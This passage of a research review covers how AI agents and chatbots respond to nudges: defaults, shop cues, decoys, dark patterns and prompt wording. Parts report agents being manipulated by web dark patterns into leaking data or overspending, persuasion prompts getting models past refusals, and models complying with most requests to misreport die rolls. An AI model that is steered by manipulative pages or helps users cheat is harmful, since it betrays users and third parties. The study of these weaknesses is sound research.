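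Average earnings rose with the discount for people and for every model. Part of that rise is automatic, because a player who reveals five cells in the discounted row spends 5 points instead of 15 and so earns 10 more without playing any differently.

### Optimal reveals

The fourth intervention was meant to improve decisions rather than steer them towards a particular basket. *Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020) sets out the method for a similar game. It treats a decision as a series of smaller ones. At each step the player has beliefs about the hidden values and can either pay for another look or stop and choose. A nudge changes this problem, for instance by making some looks cheaper.

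The designer specifies which changes are allowed and what counts as a good result, then searches for the change with the best predicted result. The optimal nudge is M̃\* = argmax f(M̃; θ), where M̃ is a changed version of the problem, θ is the true set of hidden values, and f measures how well the player is expected to do. To predict the player's behaviour, Callaway and colleagues assume that people choose each look as though they had to decide immediately afterwards. In their experiment, people given the resulting nudges made better decisions with less effort.

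In the basket game, the nudge is a set of cells that the player can see for free. Every game in this condition starts with six visible cells, three of them chosen at random. The other three are also random, or are the most extreme counts in the table, or are the cells that the calculation selects. The 2026 article gives these average net earnings:

| Player | Random cells | Extreme cells | Optimal cells |
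|---|---|---|---|
| People | 163 | 170 | 175 |
| GPT-5 | 172 | 177 | 180 |
| o3-Mini | 168 | 174 | 180 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 157 | 162 | 176 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 149 | 152 | 161 |

Of the ten models missing from the table, six also improved at each step: o3, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and every Gemini model except 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o Mini did not, and stayed between 130 and 138 points whichever cells it saw.

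This is the study's best evidence of benefit. The player sees six cells in every version, so the amount of extra text or free information can't explain the gains. The cells also don't show which basket to take, so a model has to use the numbers to benefit from them. Cherep and colleagues also tried three ways of tailoring the reveals to language models instead of people. For the stronger reasoning models, none clearly improved on the version designed for people.

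The method is harder to use outside the game because the calculation requires the true hidden values. A shop knows the details of its own products and could decide which to show first, but an operator whose agent visits other companies' shops doesn't have that information.

### Prompts, human examples and reasoning

The researchers tried two changes to the prompt. The first told the model to reason step by step before acting, known as chain-of-thought prompting, and made little difference to how models searched. The second showed each model 12 games that people had played. In the default condition, the person declined the default in half of the examples that had one.

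The human examples made some models search more like people. The team measured this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In the suggestion games, GPT-4o's statistic fell to 0.12 with the examples, and the number of cells it revealed was no longer distinguishable from people's. But neither kind of prompt removed the models' sensitivity to nudges, so a model that searched as much as people did before choosing could still follow nudges more than they did.

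Some newer models did better. In the 2026 article, o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people in their responses to defaults, suggestions or badly placed discounts. This does not show that they respond as people do, because a gap of several points can also fail to reach significance. In the preprint, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took late suggestions 43% of the time and people took them 34% of the time, but the difference was not significant. Models built for reasoning did not all do as well, since o3-Mini took every default and GPT-5 Mini took 99% of them.

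Varying reasoning effort within one model gives stronger evidence that reasoning matters. GPT-5 took 99% of defaults at minimal effort, and the rate fell as effort rose. At medium effort, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet all took the default less often than people. At higher effort, GPT-5 also followed badly placed discounts less often, but Gemini 2.5 Pro followed them more often.

In the default games, extra reasoning made GPT-5 nearly 30 times as expensive at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as expensive at medium effort. The extra spending may not have improved its choices there, since nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179 points when they had a default, including those that accepted it every time. Resisting a cue is more useful when the cue is uninformative, and in the suggestion games only o3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did as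 well as people. These models were also among the best players without any suggestions, so resisting the cue may not fully explain their results.

### Sensitivity and benefit within the game

GPT-4o's readiness to follow cues raised its earnings in some games and lowered them in others. Its average earnings rose by 17 points when it was offered a default that was usually good, but fell by at least 12, from 171 to no more than 159, when it received a random early suggestion. The drop occurred even though the games with suggestions included an extra basket and a free reveal. People's earnings barely changed with early suggestions. Someone who tested GPT-4o only with defaults would have concluded that cues improve its decisions.

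Cherep and colleagues compared each model with people on earnings, search behaviour and response to nudges. The models often differed from people more in behaviour than in earnings, so comparing earnings alone can understate the difference.

The study provides firm evidence that, in this game, many models followed defaults and early suggestions more than people did, across several hundred trials each. Whether the models benefited depended on the intervention. Good defaults raised earnings and well-chosen reveals helped most models, but random suggestions could make a model worse off.

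Both claims rest on one game with a clear goal, a price for every piece of information and essentially one wording for each cue. An appendix to the 2026 article reports that the sensitivity also appears in an environment built from real data. Cherep, still cautious about the size of the effect, told the science news site PsyPost that it "might appear differently in real-world settings" (Dolan, 2026, *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*). The team's shopping experiments are closer to those settings, but they have no table of points to show which choice was right.

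## Experiments with shopping agents

Experiments in online shops mostly measure which product an agent picks and how much a cue changes that choice. Two studies are large enough to give fairly precise figures. Both found that cues have large effects on many models, but some of what the researchers call bias may be a sensible use of the information on the page.

### Editing the pages of an online shop

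The shopping experiments by Cherep and colleagues use ABxLab, software that fetches each web page, edits a price, a rating or a line of text, and passes the result to the agent. Researchers can use it on an existing site instead of building a new one. These experiments used a mock shop from an earlier benchmark.

Each run started with two product pages open in separate tabs and the task "Add the best product from the open tabs to the shopping cart." The agent's instructions were to visit both tabs, take notes and think before each action. The run ended when the agent put a product in the cart or had taken ten actions. Both products came from the same category, their ratings differed by at most 10 percentage points, and the more expensive one cost at most 50% more. The team left out products whose titles contained phrases such as "top-rated", which could have acted as extra cues.

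Fifty pairs, ten cues and three conditions (no cue, cue on the first product, cue on the second) gave 1,500 combinations for each model. For the human baseline, the team recruited 30 people online, and each made 50 choices from the same set.

The results are in percentage points and compare the two products within each run, so an effect of 20 points means a split of roughly 60% to 40%. If a cue raises one product's share from 50% to 80%, the other's falls to 20%, and the effect is 60 points rather than 30.

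| Advantage of one product over the other | Effect on people | Range across the 17 models | Models with a larger effect than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed first | 4.0 | −35.4 to 88.8 | 13 (in either direction) |
| Higher rating | 5.0 | 2.9 to 81.2 | 16 |
| Lower price | 9.4 | −0.9 to 34.3 | 14 |
| Favoured by a cue | 9.9 | −4.0 to 37.2 | 8 |

For people, only the cues had a statistically significant effect, and most of that effect seems to have come from one cue, an endorsement by the product-review site Wirecutter. With thirty people, the estimates are imprecise, so the other three effects could be real too.

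Most models were more susceptible than people to ratings and prices, but nine of the 17 responded less than people did to cues. Cherep and colleagues' conclusion that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured therefore does not hold for cues. The paper's largest cue effects, of up to 62 points, come from later runs with more closely matched products, and the team did not test people on those.

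### Matching ratings and prices

For the later runs, the team picked new pairs with identical ratings. They then reran these pairs with the prices edited to match as well. The table gives the effects for five of the models.

| Model | Rating, original pairs | Price, original pairs | Price, equal ratings | Cue, original pairs | Cue, equal ratings | Cue, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
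| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 and o3 behaved roughly as if they compared ratings first, then prices, and used the cue only to break a tie. Once the prices were equal, the products that had been cheaper lost their advantage. This suggests that the agents were responding to the price itself rather than to something that went with it, such as a plainer description.

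Other models don't fit this rule. Cues had a large effect on Claude Sonnet 4 even when ratings and prices differed. GPT-4.1 Nano added the product it viewed first to the cart about 95% of the time, regardless of the information on the page about either product.

The wording of the cue mattered a great deal. Averaged over the models, the Wirecutter endorsement had the largest effect, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and "This product is a best seller!" Two negative cues, one saying that a newer version existed and the other that the buyer couldn't return the product, steered agents away from the product that carried them. The control pages had no added line, so a positive cue might have worked merely by adding text. The negative cues show that content matters, but not how much of the positive cues' effect it explains.

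In a smaller check, six models chose among three products instead of two. Ratings dominated the choices even more, and the cue effects ranged from 5 points for o3 to 25 for Claude Sonnet 4.

### Preferences stated by the user

Short user profiles, such as one saying that the user was on a tight budget, strongly changed the choices of six models. Cherep and colleagues describe the profiles as acting "almost like hard rules".

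When agents were given a profile of a user who highly valued expert recommendations, they followed the cue almost every time and mostly stopped responding to price and rating. With a profile of a user who didn't trust experts, the effect of the cue nearly vanished and occasionally reversed. Profiles about price and ratings had similar effects.

A sentence about the user can outweigh a shop's cues, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to protect an agent from them. It is less clear that users would be happy with the purchases. These agents tended to give up everything else for the stated preference, but someone on a tight budget may still want to pay a dollar more for a much better product. In further runs with a wider range of price gaps, once one product was clearly cheaper, widening the gap further had only a modest effect. An agent following a budget rule may therefore give up a lot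 of quality to save a little money.

The team did not ask any users which trade-offs they would have accepted. The profiles are therefore strong evidence that instructions control the agents' choices, but not that instructions lead to better ones.

### A simulated supermarket

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, adapted a 2021 experiment on people. They built a small online supermarket with six categories: tomatoes, bananas, bread, coffee beans, milk and pasta. Each category had two products, shown side by side with a picture and a brief description. In the prompt, they told the agent that the user was planning a meal for friends and needed a few more products, and instructed it to learn about the products and select "your preferred product" in each category.

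The researchers randomly assigned each run to one of three versions of the shop. The first was neutral, the second had one product preselected in every category, and the third labelled one product in each category as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers call this label a social influence nudge, although it indicates quality more than popularity.

The researchers tested six models, each with reasoning switched off and with high reasoning effort. They ran each combination of model, reasoning setting and shop 100 times, for a total of 3,600 runs. Each run produced six choices, or 21,600 in all, though choices within a run are not independent.

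In each condition, the researchers made one product of each pair the target in half the runs and the other product the target in the rest, so that the appeal of particular products would not distort the results. If agents chose the first brand of pasta in 80% of neutral runs and the second in 20%, they would choose the target in ½ × 80% + ½ × 20% = 50% of those runs. The same is true for any underlying preference p, because ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. A share well above 50% must therefore come from the nudge.

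The control runs came out at about 50%. When a product was already selected, agents bought it 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with high reasoning. They bought the product with the satisfaction label 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with reasoning.

Halimeh and colleagues say that reasoning halves susceptibility to the default and raises susceptibility to the label by about 70%. These figures are changes in odds. For the default, the odds nearly halve, from about 11.5:1 to about 6:1, while the share falls by only six points, from 92% to 86%.

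There are large differences between models that the averages do not show. The table lists the larger model from each company first. The label figures for the two Gemini models are derived from the published regression coefficients.

| Model | Default, no reasoning | Default, high reasoning | Label, no reasoning | Label, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
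| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 88% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | nearly 100% |

Reasoning reduced the default's effect mainly in the larger models and increased the label's effect mainly in the smaller ones. Halimeh and colleagues had not predicted this pattern and treat it as exploratory, which seems right. Gemini 3.5 Flash accounts for almost two-thirds of the drop in default-taking across the six models. With high reasoning, it chose as though the shop had preselected nothing. The larger models also followed the label nearly every time without reasoning, so reasoning could barely increase the label's effect on them.

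### Reasoning effort and "two systems" of thought

Halimeh and colleagues based their predictions on dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Defaults are supposed to act on System 1 because keeping a preselected option takes no thought, while a satisfaction label is supposed to act on System 2 because it works only if the chooser understands it. If high reasoning effort makes a model behave more like System 2, it should weaken the default and strengthen the label, and on average it did both.

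The researchers tested whether the reasoning setting was a fair stand-in for the two systems by asking the models to count letters, which takes people deliberate effort. Each model answered five questions 100 times at each setting. Accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with high reasoning. GPT-5.4 always counted the w's in the invented word "waspbewwy" correctly with reasoning and never without it.

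This shows that the setting helps models with a task that requires working step by step, but not that a model has two systems or that a default acts on one of them. Halimeh and colleagues accept this and say they use the theory only to describe behaviour.

The check also revealed a problem with comparing companies' models. Both Claude models got every answer right at both settings because, even with reasoning switched off, they usually spelled the word out in their visible answers, which OpenAI's models almost never did. Switching reasoning off therefore restricted Claude much less, which may be why it hardly changed how often Claude accepted defaults.

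The results from the shop only partly fit the theory. Models without reasoning followed the label 96% of the time and the default 92% of the time. If these models resembled System 1, one would expect the default to influence them more than the label.

A simpler explanation is that the label, which reports customer satisfaction, is better evidence of which product to buy than a selected box is. A model that works through the choice should therefore rely more on the label and less on the box, whether or not it has anything like two systems.

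In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) tested three "decision models" in nearly the same supermarket. These models take a list of options and return a probability for each, without generating text. They kept the default 97.5% to 99.9% of the time and followed the label 75% to 96% of the time. Kaltenpoth and colleagues see this as a System 1 pattern, since the default had the stronger effect. But one of the models, Liquid AI's d1, followed the label 96% of the time, as often as the language models did without reasoning. The task wording and browsing software also differed slightly between the two studies, so the difference between defaults and labels may not come from reasoning alone.

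In the basket game, GPT-5 accepted fewer defaults as its reasoning effort rose. Together with the supermarket experiment, this is reasonable evidence that reasoning can make some models accept fewer defaults. The supermarket experiment does not support using high reasoning effort as a general protection against cues.

### When following a cue makes sense

Both teams infer from these effects that agents are biased, but an agent with perfect judgement would also follow many of these cues, which weakens the inference.

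Suppose two cartons of milk look equally good and one has a satisfaction label. If the label is even slightly informative, so that the labelled carton has a 51% chance of being the better one, the best policy is to choose it every time, not 51% of the time, because the other carton has only a 49% chance. Choosing the labelled carton 98% of the time therefore doesn't show that an agent puts too much weight on the label.

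Accepting the default in the supermarket is even harder to call a mistake. The user had stated no preference between the products, so accepting it did the user no harm that the experiment could measure. It might have been a mistake if the agents would otherwise have chosen a different product for good reason, but the balanced design cancels out such preferences, so the pooled results can't show whether this happened.

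The same objection applies to the shopping experiments in which both products had equal ratings and prices, because a cue might be the only reason to prefer one of them. The original pairs provide better evidence, because an agent that followed a cue could be giving up a higher rating or a lower price.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, found a way to measure how much weight a model gives a cue. They showed models two matched products, added a cue to one, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. The extra price at that point is what the cue is worth to the model. These are the results for GPT-4o choosing headphones:

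| Text added to the product | Chosen at equal price | Extra price the text offset |
|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| A neutral factual sentence | about 100% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the other product's text: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | 22.3% |

At equal prices, the neutral sentence did as well as the best-seller claim, but a small price difference cancelled its effect. Neither of the other two studies included a neutral sentence as a control, so some of their large effects may come from cues that an agent would ignore for a slightly lower price.

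An agent that pays more for a product with a persuasive cue isn't necessarily biased, as Buecheler and colleagues point out. If 10,000 people bought a pair of headphones, it may well be worth paying more for. GPT-4o's choices also depended on whether a claim was relevant. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth a price premium of only 1.9% on a coffee machine, but an endorsement from suitable experts was worth 21.6%.

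Unlike the other rows of the table, the last row compares two sentences that state the same fact, so it is good evidence that presentation alone influenced GPT-4o. A shop that mentions returns may be hinting at a problem, but that is a weak reason to pay 22% more. The same wording had an effect equivalent to a price difference of 7.6% for Claude Sonnet and 1.6% for GPT-4o mini, and no effect on Llama-3.3-70B. These figures may not carry over to agents that browse, because the models read short product cards and answered with one word, and there were only six pairs of products in each of two categories.

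Several results from the shopping experiments also withstand the objection. GPT-4.1 Nano's preference for whatever it viewed first is clearly a fault, because the team randomised the order and the model ignored both rating and price. The response to "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is less clearly a fault. In the original pairs, the offer had an effect of 37 points on durable goods such as mirrors and cameras, and 42 on consumables such as cheese. A free second mirror has some value, but presumably much less than extra cheese. The similar effects suggest that agents responded partly to the wording of the offer.

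The supermarket results are still evidence that the agents were sensitive to satisfaction labels, but not that they were biased. This sensitivity matters to an operator because the agents had no way to check whether a label was true.

### Manipulative designs and decoys

A few smaller studies give the agent a clearer goal, which makes it easier to tell when a cue has done harm. *Nudging Our Future* (Shulman, 2025) tested Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, which ran on GPT-4o and worked from screenshots. Its task was to buy the best of four pencils based on price, rating and any other relevant information.

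The main experiment varied prices and ratings at random, with about 200 runs for each cue. A badge about other buyers more than doubled a pencil's odds of purchase, and a "Buy Now" button nearly tripled them. A scarcity message had no detectable effect. The button's effect is hard to interpret because the prompt told the agent to "proceed efficiently" and the button let it order straight from the shop page, so clicking it was partly a way of following instructions.

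Shulman then made two pencils equally good and put a cue on one of them. Operator bought that pencil in 16 of 20 runs with each of the three cues, including the scarcity message. When the pencil with the buyers' badge cost one cent more than the other, Operator bought it in 7 of 20 runs, compared with none of 20 without the badge. The result was similar when the difference was five cents, but the badge had no significant effect when it was 50 cents or more.

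Shulman counts these purchases as harm to the user. The harm is tiny on a pencil that cost at least $10, and a buyer could reasonably pay five cents more for a popular product. But with only 20 runs at each price, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect at larger price differences.

Decoys are a better test of whether an agent's choices are consistent. A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of the others and makes that one look good by comparison. For example, a shop might list a small bag of coffee at the same price as a large bag of the same brand, hoping more customers will choose the large bag over a rival brand. The small bag provides almost no information about which brand is better, so adding it gives an agent little reason to switch brands. Halimeh and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Kevin Bösch found that decoys influence which products browsing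 agents choose.

Dark patterns provide the most direct evidence of harm. They lead the agent away from what the user asked for, so we can recognise the failure without guessing at the user's preferences. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) built *DECEPTICON*, a set of 700 web tasks, 100 of them from real websites, that each test one manipulative design. An agent that falls for one may leak private data, sign its user up for unwanted notifications or spend more than the user intended.

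Tang and colleagues scored agents separately on whether their written reasoning mentioned the manipulation and whether their actions avoided it, because an agent can do one without the other.

In the tasks built by Cuvin and colleagues, dark patterns worked better on larger models and on models that did more reasoning. With defaults in the supermarket, by contrast, reasoning helped most in the larger models. The two studies differ too much in design to say why, but an operator can't assume that a more capable model or a higher reasoning setting will make an agent harder to manipulate. Cuvin and colleagues also tried adding defensive text to the prompt and using a second model as a guard, but neither reliably reduced the effect of the dark patterns.

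## Prompts meant to improve how AI systems behave

People add many kinds of wording to prompts in the hope of better behaviour, including the defensive text that Cuvin and colleagues tried. We can often tell more easily whether such wording helps than whether a shop's cue does, because many of the test tasks have right answers.

### Prompts against cognitive bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement, such as sticking with a bad plan because it has already cost a lot. In its 2025 report, the Behavioural Insights Team recommends several prompts to users who want less biased answers from a model. One asks the model to think slowly, either by requesting "step-by-step" reasoning or by telling it that it answers "slowly and thoughtfully". Another tells the model to adopt the identity of a person who answers that way. A third gives the model a fixed series of steps to follow. The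 Team expects only modest benefits from these prompts, because users have to remember to add them and newer models often reason step by step anyway.

The slow-thinking wording and the persona come from *Prompting Techniques for Reducing Social Bias in LLMs* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2024), which is about social stereotypes rather than cognitive biases. Kamruzzaman and Kim tested five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on nine kinds of stereotype, such as those about age, race and religion. The models filled a gap in a sentence with a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical or a neutral word. The slow-thinking persona reduced stereotypical answers by just over 3% on average.

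The largest reduction was 19%, for the small model Mistral-7B on stereotypes about beauty. That figure is the best of 45 combinations of model and stereotype, and for each combination Kamruzzaman and Kim picked the best of up to 18 prompts, so it is a poor guide to what a user should expect. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, often barely improved.

The study also contradicts part of the Behavioural Insights Team's advice, which treats "think step by step" and "answer slowly" as two versions of one technique. In all three direct comparisons, adding the step-by-step request made stereotypical answers more common. Asking plainly for answers that avoid stereotypes worked better than describing a style of thought. The best prompt overall combined that request with a human persona, and adding the slow-thinking text to it made the results worse.

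*Rationality of Thought Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the structured prompt "Rationality of Thought". The prompt tells the model to diagnose the problem, plan an approach, use probability calculations where it can, check each conclusion and weigh every alternative before answering. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, the prompt improved GPT-4's reasoning performance by nearly 20%. The gain could come from any of these steps, or just from the longer reasoning they produce.

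*BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025) provides a stronger result for step-by-step prompting, on Japanese logic problems whose correct conclusions conflict with common beliefs. GPT-4o was retested on problems it had already failed, and it solved 87% with a step-by-step prompt and 65% with a polite one. Retesting only the failures inflates both figures. If a model has an even chance of solving each problem, it will solve about half of its failures on a second attempt with the same prompt. The 22-point gap between the two prompts is therefore more informative than either figure.

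### Removing the biasing sentence

The most effective method on the Behavioural Insights Team's list edits the user's prompt instead of adding advice to it. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, planted misleading sentences in questions about finance, medicine and law. One sentence claimed that most people preferred a certain answer, which was always wrong. Another claimed that 70% of the answers in the set were of the type that was wrong for that question. A third threatened severe punishment if the model chose a particular option and it proved wrong, but none if the model made the same mistake with the other option. The option that carried the threat was the correct one.

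The method has the model split the prompt into sentences, judge which ones could cause bias, name the bias and rewrite those sentences. The model repeats this until it finds nothing left to fix, then answers the question. Each column of the table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 finance questions.

| Method | Claim about frequency | Claim about the majority | Threat of punishment | Several at once |
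|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged prompt | 88% | 87% | 52% | 19% |
| Request for step-by-step reasoning | 90% | 83% | 49% | 24% |
| Warning about bias | 91% | 94% | 53% | 50% |
| One rewrite by the model | 94% | 92% | 96% | 88% |
| Repeated diagnosis and rewriting | 95% | 93% | 96% | 96% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning had almost no effect here, and a warning helped mainly when there were several misleading sentences. Rewriting helped far more. Repeated rewriting also raised average accuracy on the finance questions for the other three models. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49% to 85%, while that of the larger Llama 3.1 model, which the planted sentences had misled much less, rose from 84% to 89%. A single rewrite and a step-by-step request each lowered that Llama model's accuracy.

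These are large gains, but every planted sentence pointed to the wrong answer, so removing it could only help. In ordinary use, knowing that most people prefer an option can be good evidence, like the satisfaction label in the supermarket experiment. The threat of punishment isn't clearly a source of bias. If one kind of mistake would badly harm the user and the other wouldn't, a model that is unsure of the answer should take this into account. Lyu and colleagues show that models can remove misleading text when told to look for it. To show that the method doesn't also remove good information, they would need to test it on questions where the added sentence is true and useful.

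### The Behavioural Insights Team's own experiment

The Behavioural Insights Team also ran an experiment for the report, but on people rather than AI systems. In August 2025, it gave 3,793 adults in the UK and the US four problems, each designed to produce a known bias. A control group worked alone. A second group could click to consult Pip, a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to consult Pip before answering. A fourth had to consult a version of Pip with instructions to make people reflect instead of giving them answers.

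Compulsory advice reduced three of the four biases. In one problem, people had taken the more reliable of two routes to an airport. Half of them learned that their passenger had missed the flight anyway, and more of this half chose the less reliable route for the next trip. The difference between the halves was 32 percentage points in the control group and 10 in the group that had to consult Pip. In another problem, people were more likely to keep a hotel booking if they had already paid a large fee. That difference was 29 points in the control group and 16 with compulsory advice. In a third, an arbitrary number shown beforehand swayed people's estimates of how many babies are born each day in the US. Compulsory advice nearly eliminated that effect, because Pip told people the answer.

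However, more people dropped out of the groups with Pip. In the control group, 94% finished, compared with 83% when Pip was optional, 70% when it was compulsory and 65% with the reflective version. If the people most prone to bias were the ones who left, Pip would look helpful even if it had no effect.

A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain the airport result. Suppose Pip had no effect, and that 24 of every 94 people who would have finished alone dropped out because they had to use it. If the full 94 would have shown a difference of 32 points and the remaining 70 showed 10, the 24 who left would need a difference of (94 × 32 − 70 × 10) ÷ 24, or about 96 points. Nearly all of them would have had to switch routes because of one missed flight. The same calculation for the hotel booking gives 67 points, which is also unlikely, though less so.

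Pip's advice didn't always help. In a problem about magazine subscriptions, compulsory advice pushed people towards the more expensive options. When the Team tried the problem, Pip sometimes pointed out that one option was a decoy and then recommended the option the decoy was meant to promote.

The experiment did compare two prompts for an AI system, because the two compulsory versions of Pip had different instructions. People who used the reflective version showed no significant reduction in the hotel bias, although its instructions sound like good practice. The arbitrary number also swayed their estimates of births almost as much as the control group's. An instruction can change a chatbot's manner as intended and still leave its users worse off.

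### Politeness, encouragement and tips

Around the end of 2023, a post on social media claimed that offering a model a tip produced better answers. Salinas and Morstatter tested this in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) on 11 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and judging grammar, using ChatGPT and three sizes of the open model Llama 2. They promised the tip for "a perfect response" but never paid it. The table shows accuracy across all the tasks, with the size of each Llama model in billions of parameters.

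| Text added to the prompt | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2, 13B | Llama 2, 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| "Thank you." | 43.1% | 56.5% | 64.4% | 78.0% |
| A refusal to tip | 35.3% | 55.2% | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| A $1 tip | 52.0% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| A $10 tip | 52.6% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| A $1,000 tip | 47.8% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 78.1% |

A $10 tip raised the smallest model's score by almost 11 points, lowered the largest Llama model's by 4, and made no real difference to ChatGPT's, so testing only the smallest model would have been misleading. The Llama models did worse with a $1,000 tip than with a $10 one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were trying harder for more money.

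Encouragement also produced mixed results. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) combined phrases such as "This will be fun!" and "You are an expert mathematician" into 60 opening messages and tested each on three small models with up to 100 school maths problems. When the models also reasoned step by step, the average message raised Mistral-7B's score on 100 problems from 35% to 40% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama's from 63% to 66%, but lowered the 13-billion-parameter Llama's from 47% to 45%. Battle and Gollapudi concluded that there may be no real trend.

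The results also show that a message's score on the problems used to choose it can overstate how well it works. The best message for the largest model scored 70% on the 100 problems used to choose it, but only 39% on another 100. That drop is too large to be luck alone, so the second set may have been harder. But a prompt that the model wrote for itself, through automatic trial and error on the second set, scored about 60% on both.

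Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful test of politeness, reported in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini 198 very hard science questions, each introduced with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". Each model answered every question 100 times with each opening, which is enough to show whether wording matters for a particular question as well as on average.

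On average, politeness made little difference. Meincke and colleagues tested two models and counted the questions each answered correctly by three standards: every time, at least 90% of the time, and at least 51% of the time. Only one of the six comparisons showed a significant difference, a gain of about 7 points for politeness with GPT-4o mini at the 51% standard. One significant result in six could easily be due to chance.

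Switching between the two openings changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. With 100 runs per opening, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of even 20 points. Politeness therefore strongly affected the model's accuracy on individual questions but did not improve it overall. The finding does not help someone writing a prompt, because they cannot tell in advance which opening will work better on a new question.

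An instruction about how to format the answer had a clearer effect. When the researchers removed it, the share of questions the model got right every time fell by about 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12 for GPT-4o mini. The instruction made no significant difference to how many questions the models got right most of the time, so it seems to have made them more consistent rather than more knowledgeable.

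Social wording can also do harm. Researchers at the Wharton School found that models are more likely to comply with requests they should refuse when prompts use established principles of persuasion. They later repeated the test on newer models.

### Messages about honesty

Reminders to be honest have a poor record with people, and the best-known one, signing a form at the top, failed in a larger replication. The best evidence on AI systems comes from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), in which 390 people wrote instructions for an agent that would report ten die rolls on their behalf. Each person earned one cent per point reported, so reporting ten sixes earned the most.

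The researchers gave four models 55 requests in which people explicitly asked for cheating. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of them, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Human agents mostly refused similar requests, although they would have earned more by complying.

Köbis and colleagues then tried three messages to stop the cheating. A general one reminded the model that dishonesty violates "principles of fairness and integrity". A specific one stated that misreporting a die roll is a form of dishonesty. The third was a ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They put each message either in the system prompt, where an operator puts standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request.

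Any of the six combinations stopped GPT-4 from cheating in most cases. The three newer models still cheated in most cases with every combination except the ban at the end of the user's request. This ban was the most effective message, and across the four models it multiplied the odds of cheating by 0.008. For a model that starts with a cheating rate of 98%, or odds of 49 to 1, this would lower the odds to about 0.4 to 1, which still leaves a cheating rate of roughly 28%.

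The team repeated the test with a tax form, on which people could under-report their earnings to reduce a payment to the Red Cross. Even without a message, the models complied with requests to cheat less often than in the first test, about 60% of the time. The ban at the end of the request again worked best, with an odds ratio of 0.06. This time the gentler reminders also led to mostly honest reports when placed there, except with Llama. The specific reminder had no detectable effect in the system prompt.

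This is stronger evidence than most of the work on prompts, because it covers two tasks and four models and measures honesty objectively. But it gives little support to honesty nudges. The message that worked reliably was a direct instruction, while the effects of the nudge-like reminders varied with the task, the model and where the reminder was placed. The effect of placement is hard to interpret, because text at the end of the request comes last in the prompt and also appears to be written by the user.

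The results favour a separate ban for each kind of cheating over a general message in the system prompt. Operators would prefer a general message because they could write it once and use it for every task. They can write a specific ban only for cheating that someone has foreseen.

### Prompts for cooperation

Better behaviour is harder to define when agents deal with each other. Researchers often use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

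Some models cooperate a great deal without encouragement. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play a game in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying, and compared it with 112 people from an earlier experiment.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% |
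| Cooperates after the other player has cooperated | 31% | 98% |
| Cooperates after the other player has defected | 6% | 2% |

GPT-4o cooperated almost every time whatever the payoffs, and raising the stated value of a point from 50 cents to $5,000 made no difference. Given the same prompts, the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated. Switching models therefore changed the cooperation rate more than any prompt could have raised it in GPT-4o.

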